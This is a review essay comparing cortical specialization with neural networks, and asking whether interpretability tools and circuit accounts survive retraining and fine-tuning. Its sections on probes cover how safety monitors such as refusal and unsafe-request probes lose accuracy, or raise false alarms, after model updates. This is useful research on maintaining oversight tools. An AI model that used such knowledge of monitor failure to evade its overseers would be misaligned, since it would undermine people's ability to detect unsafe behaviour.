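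Strengthening an existing circuit resembles what Makin and Krakauer call ordinary plasticity. Converting a language model to diffusion is more like the ferret surgery, because each token position starts receiving input from the text that follows it. But the surgery rerouted one sense in a newborn brain, while conversion retrains a network that is already trained and changes its data, training objective and method of generation all at once.

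### Critical learning periods

Further training does not always undo the effects of earlier training. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille and colleagues tested whether image networks have a sensitive period like the one for vision in young animals. They trained networks on images blurred to simulate cataracts, then switched to clear images after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data). They plotted each network's final accuracy against the time of the switch.

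*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) used a similar blur, shrinking images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8, a sixteenth as many, and then enlarging them again.

A 2025 replication, *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on blurred images had lower final accuracy than networks trained only on clear ones, even after 160 further epochs of clear images. Achille and colleagues found that sensitivity to blur peaked at around epoch 30, during the early period of rapid learning, and that blur introduced much later had little or no effect.

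Training on upside-down images or with swapped labels caused no lasting harm comparable to that from blur. Upside-down images probably do less damage because they still contain the fine edges and textures that early layers detect, while blur removes them. Lasting harm can also occur without poor image quality. In the replication, networks that first trained on only 1,000 samples ended up with an even larger deficit. In both cases, the network may have settled on a solution while it had too little information.

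Achille and colleagues also found a critical period in a simpler network with a fixed learning rate, so the smaller corrections that come with a falling learning rate probably don't fully explain the effect. The multisensory experiment also used a fixed learning rate. When the input to one of two pathways was blurred, units became polarized, relying mainly on one pathway.

The closest comparison is Wiesel and Hubel's experiment on kittens with one eye closed. In animals, though, changes in the maturing brain help end the sensitive period, while these networks' weights stay adjustable under the same learning rule. The networks tested were also small image networks, so the results do not establish that language models have a comparable period.

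### Whether old probes still work

Someone inspecting a model would like to keep using the same tools after the model changes. Probes are the simplest case because they depend on a single direction in the activations. Researchers often evaluate them by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

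Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect unsafe requests, then applied them unchanged to a chat version and a reasoning version of each model. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set. The probes still worked because they need only part of the original signal, and a 35-degree rotation leaves cos 35°, or 82%, of it along the old direction.

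*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Duan tested four kinds of probe on two models. After common types of lightweight fine-tuning, the probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. Storing the weights less precisely, without further training, caused such a drop in only 1% to 3% of cases.

The difference depends partly on what the probe detects. Across all updates, probes that detect personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless ones. Duan trained the refusal probes on XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos used, so the two results largely agree where they overlap. XSTest may make probes look better than they are. On another set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't.

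Retraining repaired most of the failed probes, which means fine-tuning had moved the information rather than erased it. Duan also realigned the new activations with the old ones without labels, which repaired all 111 failures in a targeted test. Similarly, a fixed decoder for mouse cortex gradually loses accuracy as neurons change roles. But the mice were repeating a task they had already mastered, while fine-tuning deliberately changes a network's behavior.

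A probe can raise many more false alarms after a model update even if its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's alarm threshold so that it flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, an update raised this to 15.12%, although AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in the main tests. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking of prompts stays the same, and so does AUC, but many harmless prompts can cross the threshold. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts fixed the problem.

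The first stage of fine-tuning after pretraining may cause most of the change in a probe direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) followed one such direction through the training stages of two Olmo models. Between the base model and the later versions, the direction rotated by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 in the larger one, but it differed by less than 4 degrees among the later versions. It may therefore be better to train a probe after this first stage than on the base model.

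### Whether old features still work

Sparse autoencoders depend on thousands of directions, so more can go wrong. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. But one trained on the base version of Gemma 2B reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues later found that reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse on chat models, and that the old features remained relevant but became active in different patterns.

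Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that fine-tuning can change features much more than the activations they come from. He fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. The activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. But when he passed them through the original autoencoder, the similarity of the feature activations fell as low as 0.557. The largest changes were in the late layer he examined.

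Part of this gap may come from the autoencoder. A feature switches off when its input falls below a threshold, so a small change in the activations can produce a large change in the list of active features. A cosine of 0.96 also indicates less similarity than it might seem to, since it corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

An autoencoder trained on a network's activations can still reconstruct them well after some kinds of damage to the network. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with a method called Wanda, and the original autoencoder's unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7% and left far fewer features active. Even when reconstruction is good, individual features may have changed meaning.

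### When the information stays but its use changes

An interpretability tool that still works after fine-tuning may reveal little about how the model now reaches its answers. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on base models could often recover information from chat models that had learned to refuse questions about it. Fine-tuning had changed the models' responses without erasing this information from their internal representations.

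Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what probes could detect inside six base models and their fine-tuned versions with the answers the models gave. When the models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI, probes separated the two kinds of text well but the models' answers did not, and fine-tuning made the answers worse on average. Fine-tuning improved the answers when the models judged whether negated statements were true. Probes were nearly perfect on this task in every model, but several base models failed to use the information until fine-tuning corrected their answers.

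Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The models' answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. The results of the probes on the text itself changed little, so anyone relying on them would have missed both the improvement and the new errors.

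## Training methods that make specialization more regular

In ordinary training, a function can form almost anywhere in a network, and its location often differs between runs. Researchers can restrict where functions form by adding a rule to training, usually a penalty. Papers on such rules tend to conflate three possible gains, although a method can produce one without the others. A network becomes more modular if its parts serve separate tasks, and more legible if people can describe what each part does. Its specialization becomes more recurrent if retraining produces the same parts.

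### A cost on long connections

The units of an ordinary artificial network have no positions, so a connection between any two costs the same. In the brain, long fibers take up space and energy. Researchers have imitated this by placing units on a sheet. One model of the visual areas that recognize faces, objects and scenes has three stages, each a 32-by-32 grid, on top of a standard image network. Training minimizes

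task error + λ × wiring cost

The wiring penalty rises with the strength of each connection and the square of its length, so a connection three times as long as an equally strong one gets nine times the penalty. Separate clusters for faces, objects and scenes formed on the sheet without being assigned locations. Accuracy hardly fell even when λ was large.

The penalty produced these clusters only when the researchers also restricted how units could excite or inhibit each other. No clusters formed when every unit could do both. Weak clusters formed when each unit could do only one, and strong clusters formed when the connections between stages were all excitatory, as most connections between cortical areas are. Neighboring units then receive positive signals from the same nearby units, which makes their responses similar.

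The clusters were also only partly separate. Removing the 20% of units around the center of one cluster impaired performance on its own category most, but also significantly impaired performance on the other two. Researchers have since trained language models with similar spatial constraints.

### Penalties on weights and activity

A penalty can also apply to every connection regardless of length. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three layers of 300 units to compute five arithmetic rules at once, including a + b, ab and a(a + b). They added an L1 penalty with strength l. This penalty is proportional to the average size of the weights and pushes weights of little use to zero.

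The researchers then estimated how much removing each weight would change the output for each rule, and scored how far the important weights' influence was concentrated on a single rule. In the deepest of the three hidden layers, the median score rose from 0.277 without the penalty to 0.481 at l = 1 and 0.883 at l = 5. The first layer remained largely shared between rules. The researchers trained 30 networks per setting, and this difference between layers recurred. These results show that the degree of modularity recurs, but they don't show that the same modules do, because the score would be just as high if every run used different weights for each rule.

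The parts for different rules could also work in new combinations. Joining the parts for addition and multiplication produced a(a + b) without retraining, and so did computing a² and ab separately and adding them. At l = 5 and l = 10, both routes did at least as well as the full network. These results do not establish which route, if either, the network normally uses. The full network was trained under the same penalty, so comparing against it does not measure how much the penalty reduces accuracy.

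An L2 penalty, which charges for squared weights, produced larger and less specialized parts. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, offer an explanation. Their network had three layers of 32 units, four inputs and four outputs, and each output depended on only one input. It could solve the task with four separate channels, or by mixing the inputs and unmixing them later. During training, the researchers added random noise to each unit's activity h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. With one hidden layer, noise of strength σ raises the expected squared error by

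σ² Σ w²|h|^α

where w is a weight leaving the unit. If α is 0, all units receive equally strong noise and the expression becomes σ²Σw², which is an L2 penalty. This penalty cannot distinguish separate channels from mixed ones. Suppose two hidden units have outgoing weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each supplies one output. The squared weights add up to 2. Rotating the units by 45 degrees gives weights of about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which mix the channels, and the total is still 2.

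As expected, uniform noise produced no modules in the experiments, whereas noise that grew with activity (α = 1 or 2) produced four. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but the predictions worse. Adding the penalty directly to the training loss also produced modules, without the randomness. However, the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. This is a serious obstacle for language, because language has far more than four parts and they are rarely independent.

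Bali and colleagues found that weight decay, which is closely related to the L2 penalty, makes attention heads recur more reliably. If the results from these small networks carry over to transformers, weight decay makes specialization recur more reliably without making it more modular.

In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained small recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, with a penalty on the information that two groups of units shared. The groups' activity became distinct before their connections did. The researchers infer that functional specialization probably drives structural change. But their penalty acts on activity, so one might expect activity to change first in these networks, regardless of what happens in a developing brain.

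### Transformers with very few connections

The most impressive gain in interpretability comes from training language models with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well.

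One circuit uses nine connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is much better evidence of understanding a circuit than describing examples already seen. But the researchers studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work.

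These more legible sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a possible way around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model's answer shifted as expected. This is promising, but they tested only two simple tasks, and the effect was weaker in the second.

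#### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights instead of selected circuits. They deleted one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule describing where the deletion changed the predictions. They tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight first only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight recovered at least 75% of its effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second.

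In a sparse model trained on simple stories, 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights had a reliable short description of when they matter, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. The share was 15% in a model from Gao and colleagues and 0.4% in the dense Pythia-70m. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack such a description. These descriptions also don't specify what a weight contributes when it matters.

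A model can be legible even if it failed to learn properly. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight transformers that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Three did not learn properly. The paper warns that such broken models can be "deceptively legible", so it excluded them for poor predictions before measuring legibility.

#### Whether sparse and dense models share circuits

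Studying a sparse model would be more useful if dense models contained the same circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested whether they do, using transformers of about 416 million parameters that predicted the next step of short logical proofs. They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, a much lower sparsity than in the models above.

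Selecting the ten most connected heads in each circuit gave an overlap of 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by list order. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.028. Head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained networks, so this low overlap does not rule out heads with matching functions. A comparison that avoided this problem by grouping connections by layer and type also found overlap close to chance (0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline). In one example, the two models followed the same broad route with different components. The models may therefore share a general method, but this is poor support for using one as a part-by-part guide to the other.

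### Competition between groups of neurons

Another approach makes groups of neurons compete for inputs. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a 512-neuron layer of a small image network into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest activity stayed on. They added this term to the loss, multiplied by 0.1:

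average entropy of each image's routing − entropy of the average routing

Entropy is 0 when one group receives everything and highest when all groups receive equal shares. With two images and two groups, A and B, the term takes these values:

| Image 1 | Image 2 | Average entropy | Entropy of the average | Added loss before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | All to B | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
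| All to A | All to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half to each | Half to each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The loss is lowest when each image goes clearly to one group and different images go to different groups. The loss does not use the images' labels, but the groups still came to specialize in related classes, such as dogs or vehicles.

Accuracy on 100 classes was 57.84%, compared with 58.77% for the ordinary network. The group an image activated most gave 0.649 of a possible 1.39 units of information about its class, compared with 0.036 in the ordinary network when divided into the same kind of blocks.

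Ablation shows that measuring which group responds most exaggerated the gain in modularity in the first of these layers. Removing a group there lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11.4 points on the others. This difference of 11.0 points was only slightly larger than the 10.6 points in the ordinary network. The method did better in the next layer, where the difference was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network.

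There is some evidence that the groupings recur across training runs, though they are far from identical. Rossigneux and Haroun trained separate networks with four, eight and 16 groups. Of the pairs of classes that shared a group in the four-group network, 28% also did so in the eight-group network, twice the 14% expected by chance. If each group had split in half, the figure would have been about 48%, since dividing 25 classes in two separates just over half the pairs.

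### Sending training data to chosen parts

Developers can choose where in a network a function develops. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by controlling which training examples could change which parts of a network. Ordinarily every example can adjust every weight, but in gradient routing the developer supplies masks that block or weaken some adjustments, depending on the example. For instance, a developer could let text about dangerous viruses change only one region, then delete that region after training.

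The method worked even when the researchers applied it to only part of the relevant data. This matters because nobody can label every dangerous passage in a large training set.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) modifies the procedure:

1. When the model trains on text it should later forget, block changes to all weights outside the chosen region.
2. When it trains on text it should retain, switch the chosen region off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
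3. After training, set the region's weights to zero.

The original method blocks the learning signal as it passes through activations. This also alters the signal reaching other weights, and some of the unwanted knowledge can still enter them. Directly blocking changes to the weights reduces both problems.

Gradient routing makes a network modular along boundaries the developer chooses. The developer knows what each region is for, but still has to find out how it works. The method also cannot isolate an ability that nobody labeled. If others can retrain the model, deleting a region may not remove its ability permanently, since small language models have relearned concepts after researchers deleted the neurons responsible.

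### More repeatable sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also leave the model alone and make the description of it more repeatable. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L2 penalty to sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-70M:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstructed activation, E contains the weights that detect features, and D is the dictionary. The researchers fixed the length of every dictionary direction, so in practice the penalty affected only E. Across three seeds, the share of active features that recurred rose from under 2% to about 35%.

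Much of this increase came from eliminating features. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of recurring features rose from at most about 330 (under 2% of the original dictionary) to about 600 (35% of the survivors), a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with a smaller dictionary would learn similar features, but they did not test one.

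The features did not become easier to interpret. Average scores for automatically written explanations stayed about the same, and with the penalty only 185 of 300 sampled features received a valid explanation, compared with all 300 without it. Adding a feature's direction to the model's activations changed the text as intended in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%, but the 13.0% excludes features without valid explanations. Counting those as failures would reduce it to 8.0%.

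Gerasimov and colleagues made features recur more often without shrinking the dictionary. They pooled features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as a standard one. This result is better for producing a repeatable description, although the further training made some features less likely to reappear. Neither method makes the parts of the underlying model recur when developers retrain it.

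### Why most penalties leave location open

A penalty can determine where a function develops only if it treats some locations differently from others, and most of these penalties do not. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections does not change the number or size of the weights, so a sparsity penalty cannot determine which neuron performs which function.

Sparsity can remove one kind of ambiguity between training runs, the rotation of the residual stream. In two dimensions, a component that reads from one coordinate has weights (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation it needs (0.71, 0.71), and sparse training discourages the extra nonzero weight. Sparse networks from different runs might therefore be easier to compare, because researchers would only have to match units one to one. Researchers could test this by training several very sparse transformers from different seeds and checking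 whether matched units have the same effects when ablated.

| Added rule | Rearrangements it cannot distinguish | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Rotations and reorderings | Neither directions nor positions |
| L1 penalty or few nonzero weights | Reorderings of units | Which directions carry the signals |
| Competition between equal groups | Swaps of whole groups | Which inputs share a group |
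| Cost on long connections | Turns and mirror images of the whole sheet | Which functions are neighbors |
| Gradient routing | Reorderings within a region | Which region learns from which data |

A layout on a square sheet has only eight rotated or mirrored versions, so an inspector could easily try them all. But penalizing long connections might also allow quite different arrangements of the clusters. The researchers who built the visual model did not explain why areas appear in the same places in different individuals, but they expected connections with other parts of the brain to be part of the reason. In the embryonic cortex, chemical gradients make one end of the sheet different from the other before the areas form. Gradient routing comes closest to this because the developer makes the regions different in advance, but it works only for functions the developer can already name.

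## The argument from cortex to networks, premise by premise

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons about artificial networks from the cortex. The hopeful argument has five steps:

1. A nearly uniform sheet of cortex develops the same specialized areas in each person.
2. The cause is learning from similar input.
3. Networks trained on similar data share this cause.
4. Their specialization will therefore recur from one training run to the next.
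5. If specialization recurs, an account of one model's circuits will carry over to other models.

The pessimistic argument starts from cases such as the ferrets whose auditory cortex responded to light. If experience can freely reorganize the cortex, learned specialization is unstable. Networks also learn from experience, so accounts of their circuits will not stay accurate.

### The universal-learning-machine debate

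Most explicit comparisons between cortex and networks come from a debate about how much of the mind is innate. In *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012), the Google researchers Dean, Corrado and Shlens asked whether the regular structure of the cortex implies a single algorithm that works on many kinds of input. Jacob Cannell defended a version of this idea in his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*.

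Cannell contrasted two hypotheses. Under evolved modularity, the genome specifies many specialized mental programs, such as those for recognizing faces or choosing a mate. Under universal learning, the genome supplies only the learning machinery, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else. His evidence for universal learning included the rewired ferrets and blind people who use their visual cortex to interpret echoes. He also noted that many learning algorithms develop features like those of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data. But he conceded that the near-identical layout of the cortex in different people seems to favor innate modules.

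Steven Byrnes defends a similar view in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, an essay last revised in January 2026. He thinks the cortex starts out useless to the animal and becomes useful only through learning. He argues, in part, that if every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, it is hard to see how different parts could handle vision, language and planning unless each learned its job. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to disagree. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes the most direct comparison, likening the newborn cortex to an untrained neural network.

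It is unclear how many neuroscientists agree. The organizers of *Survey on cortical uniformity* sent their questions to 135 experts and received six replies.

Other writers argue from modularity itself. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) calls modularity a fundamental principle of both brains and AI. Its examples include the layers of a network, the built-in subnetworks of mixture-of-experts models, and learned induction heads. Finding modularity in this broad sense does not show that the same modules recur. Both this review and *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) mainly argue that engineers should build modules into AI systems, which is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce the same modules every time.

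### Whether the cortex starts uniform and ends up alike

Gene activity in the human fetus is evidence against the idea that the cortex starts as a uniform sheet. *New insights into the development of the human cerebral cortex* reports that differences in gene activity between cortical regions are more evident early in fetal life than around birth or afterward. Someone who compared regions only at birth might therefore mistake the cortex's greater uniformity at that stage for its starting state.

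A supporter of the hopeful argument can reply that different gene activity does not mean different computation. Byrnes accepts that the genome may set the large-scale wiring and give regions different learning rates, as long as the cortex does nothing useful before it learns. This is a reasonable defense of learning from scratch, but it does not support the hopeful argument, because if regions differ before learning, those differences could explain why areas end up in the same places.

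The claim that everyone ends up with the same areas holds for the coarse map, but finer differences between people appear early. *Unique local gradient-based functional fingerprints enable precisely identifying individual infants over ages* (2026) told individual infants apart using maps of their functional connectivity.

### What makes the cortical map regular

Shared input cannot be the only cause. Adding a source of the signaling protein FGF8 at the back of the mouse cortex produced a second touch area, even though the animals' whiskers were unchanged. Monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop face patches, so input matters too.

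Supporters of universal learning can accept all of this, because their hypothesis is about the origin of skills, not their location in the brain. Visual cortex could learn all its skills from visual input and still be at the back of the head because of inherited wiring. So even if Cannell and Byrnes are right, the map's regularity need not come from learning.

The hopeful argument therefore depends on which causes of regularity a transformer shares.

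| Cause in the cortex | Counterpart in an ordinarily trained transformer |
|---|---|
| Chemical gradients across the sheet | None within a layer, though the order of the layers gives some guide to position |
| Inherited long-range wiring | Very little, since all components share the residual stream |
| Cost of long connections | None |
| Noise that grows with a neuron's activity | None |
| Timing of development | Partial |
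| Statistics of the input | Strong |

MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes peak selection, a principle proposed by Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete, in which a smooth gradient combined with local competition produces sharply separated modules. This could help explain how gradual chemical differences in the cortex lead to abrupt borders. Units in a transformer layer may also compete, but before training nothing distinguishes one end of the layer from the other.

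Artificial neural networks also mostly lack inherited wiring. Mixture-of-experts models have separate subnetworks, but these usually start out interchangeable, so the architecture sets their number without determining what each one learns.

The missing costs matter more for where specialization forms than for whether it forms. Salatiello cites simulations in which networks became modular when they had to minimize connection costs, even in an unchanging environment. But Han and colleagues found groups of neurons for language and reasoning in models that have no energy cost for activity, and reasonably conclude that specialization does not require such a cost. They think interference may be enough, for example when a model predicting the end of a detective novel has to reason about motives, physical evidence and grammar at once. Interference could explain why separate groups form, but it would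 not give any group a fixed location.

Noise may also make modules more likely. Qian and colleagues added activity-dependent noise to small networks. They describe modular solutions as a vanishingly small part of all possible solutions, and suggest that such noise helps explain why modularity is common in brains. If so, the cortex is under a pressure toward modularity that ordinary training lacks.

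The timing of cortical development has a partial counterpart in networks, which also learn in a typical order. *Rapid Changes in Cortical and Subcortical Brain Regions after Early Bilateral Enucleation* reports that in mice, waves of spontaneous activity in the retina help set up the visual map during the first week after birth, and another type of wave follows in the second week. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper urging researchers to study how training shapes models, cites evidence that language models' predictions first reflect the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. This order holds across model sizes and designs. But it describes the network as a whole, whereas cortical regions may learn at different rates that change with age. These differences could help determine which region learns what.

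Input statistics are the best counterpart. Image networks trained on natural pictures develop similar edge detectors in their first layer, as Olah and colleagues note, and neurons in primary visual cortex also respond to edges. Input can also affect whether a network divides up its work. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) found that networks on complex tasks, such as ones where the right response depends on context, developed specialized groups of neurons only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning it varied in few independent ways. These groups emerged without anatomical constraints. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) derived conditions on the data under which each neuron in an energy-efficient network should represent a single variable. The range of the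 variables' values matters more than whether they are statistically independent.

Networks of different design can specialize differently even when they learn the same tasks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. One design passed each unit's input through the softplus function, and the other used tanh, which levels off at both ends. They compared two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. In the softplus network, 74% of units specialized in one of the two, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

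### How much recurrence to expect

If input statistics are the main shared cause, networks should develop similar functions from similar data, but the locations of those functions should vary, because input statistics cannot determine which of two interchangeable units takes on a function. The retraining experiments broadly fit this prediction. Heads that attend to the previous token formed at about the same stage in every run, though not always in the same layer, and fewer than 6% of GPT-2 small's neurons had a close counterpart in another run.

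Brains may vary in the same way at a fine scale. Byrnes mentions that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a brain structure that mixes incoming signals. He suspects that the cortex has similar local randomness. If he is right, brain development has something like a random seed and still produces a reliable map of areas.

Han and colleagues see the modules in language models as a case of convergence, like the wings that bats and birds evolved independently. This is a good argument that a division of labor is useful. But bat wings are mostly skin stretched between long fingers, while birds fly with feathers. Someone who had only studied birds might guess that another flying animal has wings, but would be wrong about how those wings work. Language models also learn from text written by people, so their similarity to human brains arose less independently than the similarity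 between bats and birds.

A different objection is that two people are a poor analogy for two models trained from different random weights. Some researchers say the cortex starts with useful abilities supplied by evolution, which they call "evolutionary pretraining". On this view, two people resemble two models fine-tuned from the same base model. The similarity of their brains would then be a reason to expect circuits to survive fine-tuning, but not to expect them to reappear after training from new random weights.

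Byrnes rejects evolutionary pretraining because he thinks the newborn cortex has no useful abilities. Even if he is right, the objection still holds in a weaker form, because people share genes that lay out the cortex before it learns. A better comparison might be two networks that start from identical weights but are trained on the same data in different orders. If their parts matched much more closely than those of networks with different starting weights, a shared starting point would explain much of why specialization recurs.

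### Same modules, different algorithms

The step from recurring specialization to transferable circuit accounts would fail even if every module recurred perfectly. Suppose that two models have identical maps of which neurons matter for which tasks. In both, the same share of neurons serves addition and subtraction, and ablating those neurons ruins arithmetic but not grammar. The models still add in different ways:

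- Model A works in columns. For 36 + 59 it adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, and gets 9 in the tens column.
- Model B estimates that the answer is between 90 and 99 and separately works out that it ends in 5.

Both models output 95. The Jaccard overlap between two tasks depends only on which neurons are in each task's set, so it stays the same however those neurons do the addition. Ablating the whole module would not distinguish the models either.

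Model B could get 42 + 57 wrong even though the sum has no carry. If it put the answer between 100 and 109, it would combine that range with the correct last digit and answer 109. An inspector who had studied only model A might miss this error, having concluded that sums without a carry are safe. A monitor built to read model A's carry signal wouldn't work on model B either, because model B has no such signal.

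Activation patching inside the module could reveal the difference. Copying the carry signal from 36 + 59 into 32 + 51 should change model A's answer from 83 to 93, whereas model B has no carry signal to copy. The inspector would have to repeat this test on each new model, but would still save time by knowing where the module is and which algorithm to test for.

There is some evidence for this possibility. A tiny network trained on XOR was compatible with two different algorithms even with its weights fixed. Biderman and colleagues also cite work on hundreds of small models in which different attention patterns went with different behavior on unfamiliar inputs. More encouragingly, they cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across model sizes and stages of training even though the components involved changed. Circuit accounts may therefore carry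 over if they describe the algorithm, but finding the same map of modules again is not enough to show that the algorithm is the same.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because two models can look different neuron by neuron and still have comparable modules. Saha and colleagues searched for modules first among single units and then among subspaces, which are sets of directions that can each involve many units. Their score is high when ablating each of the two modules impairs only its own task.

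| Where they looked for modules | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotating the activations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network has no modules when judged by its single units. Its subspaces do separate the two tasks, though less cleanly than in the softplus network. The researchers fitted the subspaces to those tasks, so the result shows that the computations are separable, but not that these subspaces are the network's only natural divisions. Their tests of ordinary vision and language models are weaker evidence, because they measured which inputs looked similar within each subspace rather than how ablation changed the model's behavior.

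### Whether experience rewrites everything

The pessimistic argument overstates how freely experience changes the cortex. The ferrets had surgery as newborns, and their auditory cortex only switched from one sense to another. In adults who lost a hand, the brain's map of it survived. Better support for pessimism comes from some areas of the mouse cortex, where single neurons change roles within weeks, but those areas keep their functions.

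Rewiring does not necessarily imply instability either. Cannell took the ferret experiment as evidence that data determines function. If so, a system that keeps receiving the same kind of data should keep roughly the same functions. The hopeful and pessimistic arguments both assume that input strongly shapes function, and differ mainly over whether the input will stay the same. Developers largely control a network's training data, so they can judge how much its input has changed better than neuroscientists can for a brain.

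Byrnes has a more specific worry about future brain-like AI. Such a system would keep learning as it ran, so its developers might have to repeatedly pause it for new analysis while less careful competitors left theirs running. This is a serious problem for systems that learn continuously, but a model whose weights stay fixed between updates needs new analysis only after an update. Byrnes also points out that a model could contain millions of learned concepts that each take careful work to understand, which would be a problem even if the model never changed.

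Evidence from neural networks gives better grounds for pessimism than evidence from the cortex. Some probes failed after ordinary fine-tuning, and converting language models to text diffusion moved important connections to much earlier layers on some tasks.

### Explaining a circuit by its history

Biderman and colleagues think researchers should spend less effort describing finished models and more finding out why training produces particular mechanisms. They propose three increasingly difficult goals: predicting a property before training ends, adjusting training partway through if the property is undesirable, and designing training to produce a desired property reliably.

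Two examples show what researchers can miss by studying only a finished model. Some neurons in image networks respond mainly to a single class of object, so they once looked promising for interpretability. Later experiments showed that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training. In the second example, language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves. Researchers confirmed that the representation led to the improvement by changing when it developed. The FGF8 experiments provided the same kind of evidence for the cortex.

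Someone checking one fixed model can reply that none of this is necessary. A monitor only has to work on that model, on the inputs it will receive, until the next update, so it doesn't matter whether the same circuit would form in another training run. Olah and colleagues likewise expected circuit research to remain worthwhile without universality, as long as it focused on a few important models. Neuroscientists do something similar when they locate the language network separately in each volunteer.

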